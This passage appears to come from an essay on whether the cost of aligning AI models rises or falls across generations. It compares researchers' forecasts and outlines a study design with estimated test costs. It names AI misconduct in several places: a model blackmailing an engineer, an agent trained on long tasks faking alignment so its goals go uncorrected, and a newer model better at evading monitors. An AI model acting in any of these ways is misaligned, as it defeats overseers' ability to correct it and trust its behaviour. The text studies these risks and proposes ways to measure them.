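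Barak's view implies that the cost of alignment will rise steadily. For example, if each generation had to be ten times as reliable as the last, cost were inversely proportional to the failure rate, and better methods cut costs fourfold each time, the total would grow 2.5-fold per generation and nearly 16-fold over three. He also rejects the idea that present models are aligned well enough to take over the research, partly because companies will be using them for higher-stakes work in the meantime. He is encouraged that models have kept improving beyond the point where people can supervise them reliably, which has been possible because they do not scheme much and so can monitor one another. If they began to scheme, he thinks it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

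Hubinger puts less weight on the trend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that the faults developers have corrected so far were easy because people could see them. For example, a model that blackmails an engineer usually writes down its reasons. If alignment consisted only of removing such faults, he would compare it to making steam engines safe, but he thinks it may still be as hard as the Apollo programme.

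He gives two main reasons to expect harder faults. The first is that a stronger model may imitate what it predicts a real superintelligence would be like, and a misaligned character of that kind could hide its intentions well. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training favours characters from fiction, whose misconduct is often theatrical.

The second reason, which worries Hubinger more, is training on long tasks such as running a business. These tasks reward acquiring resources and influence, and enough of this training could produce an agent with stable goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to appear aligned so that its developer did not change those goals. Its behaviour would then earn good scores, and training would no longer correct it. In early 2024, he gave this path a 20–25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he thought that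 developers had barely begun to encounter it. By contrast, he lowered his estimate for misalignment from pretraining alone from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

If he is right, the cost of alignment will stay low until training on long tasks becomes common and then rise abruptly, perhaps to the point where no known method works. A falling cost today would not count against this. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors, as he expected of such models, but an ability to hide misconduct is not evidence of a hidden goal.

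The evidence from 2026 so far best fits Barak's account. Developers corrected particular faults with little effort, as Leike would expect, but still added staff, compute and delays because they wanted more reliability than those corrections provided. The misconduct behind the delays was visible, so it is the easy kind in Hubinger's terms and provides little evidence about his main concern.

People who agree that alignment needs more time disagree about how much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His company's six-week delay is long by the industry's standards, since the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of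 slowdown. Lifland does not think that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. This estimate concerns the cost of discovering how to align a superintelligence, so a falling cost of aligning present models does little to contradict it.

### A controlled study

To separate the three factors, researchers would have to vary one at a time. They could take four base models of similar size from successive generations of one family and give each the same capability training. They would then align every model with two fixed recipes, one from several years ago and one current, using six amounts of data and three runs at each amount, for a total of 144 trained models. For each combination of base model and recipe, they would report the smallest amount of data, compute and staff time that met the target.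 If a recipe never met it, they would record that it needed more than the largest amount tried.

The same results would show the cost of reaching a rate of 10 per cent or 1 per cent, so researchers would not need separate training runs for each target. Newer base models may have read about older tests, so people who had not seen the training data would have to write new ones afterwards. The tests would need to cover chat and agents separately, and researchers would have to estimate how often each model recognised them.

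Testing would probably account for most of the expense. Supporting a claim that a model fails at most 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure in each situation. With ten situations, the 144 models would need 432,000 runs, or about 18 billion tokens if each run were as long as the records in *LIMI*.

This design would measure the trend but not test Hubinger's main prediction. To test that, the researchers would need to give some copies increasing amounts of training on long tasks, and restrict some of the people or models supervising alignment training so that those supervisors could not fully check the work. Planting a known hidden goal in a few models would show whether the tests could detect one. Leike, Barak and Hubinger have not stated their views in terms of cost, but their arguments suggest different results.

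| Author | Old target, newer models | Target that rises with the stakes | Long tasks and supervisors who cannot check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Cost falls | Manageable increase | Sharp rise, unless aligned models can do the research |
| Barak | Cost falls | Cost rises with each generation | Further rise, and little reliable measurement if models scheme |
| Hubinger | Cost stays low | Cost stays low for visible faults | Sudden jump, possibly beyond any amount tried |

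Researchers outside the leading companies could run a small version on open model families such as Qwen, though they would not know everything that changed between releases. A developer with its own older base models could control those differences much better. It could also test whether the chat data that was enough before Claude 4 would still align a newer model used only for chat.
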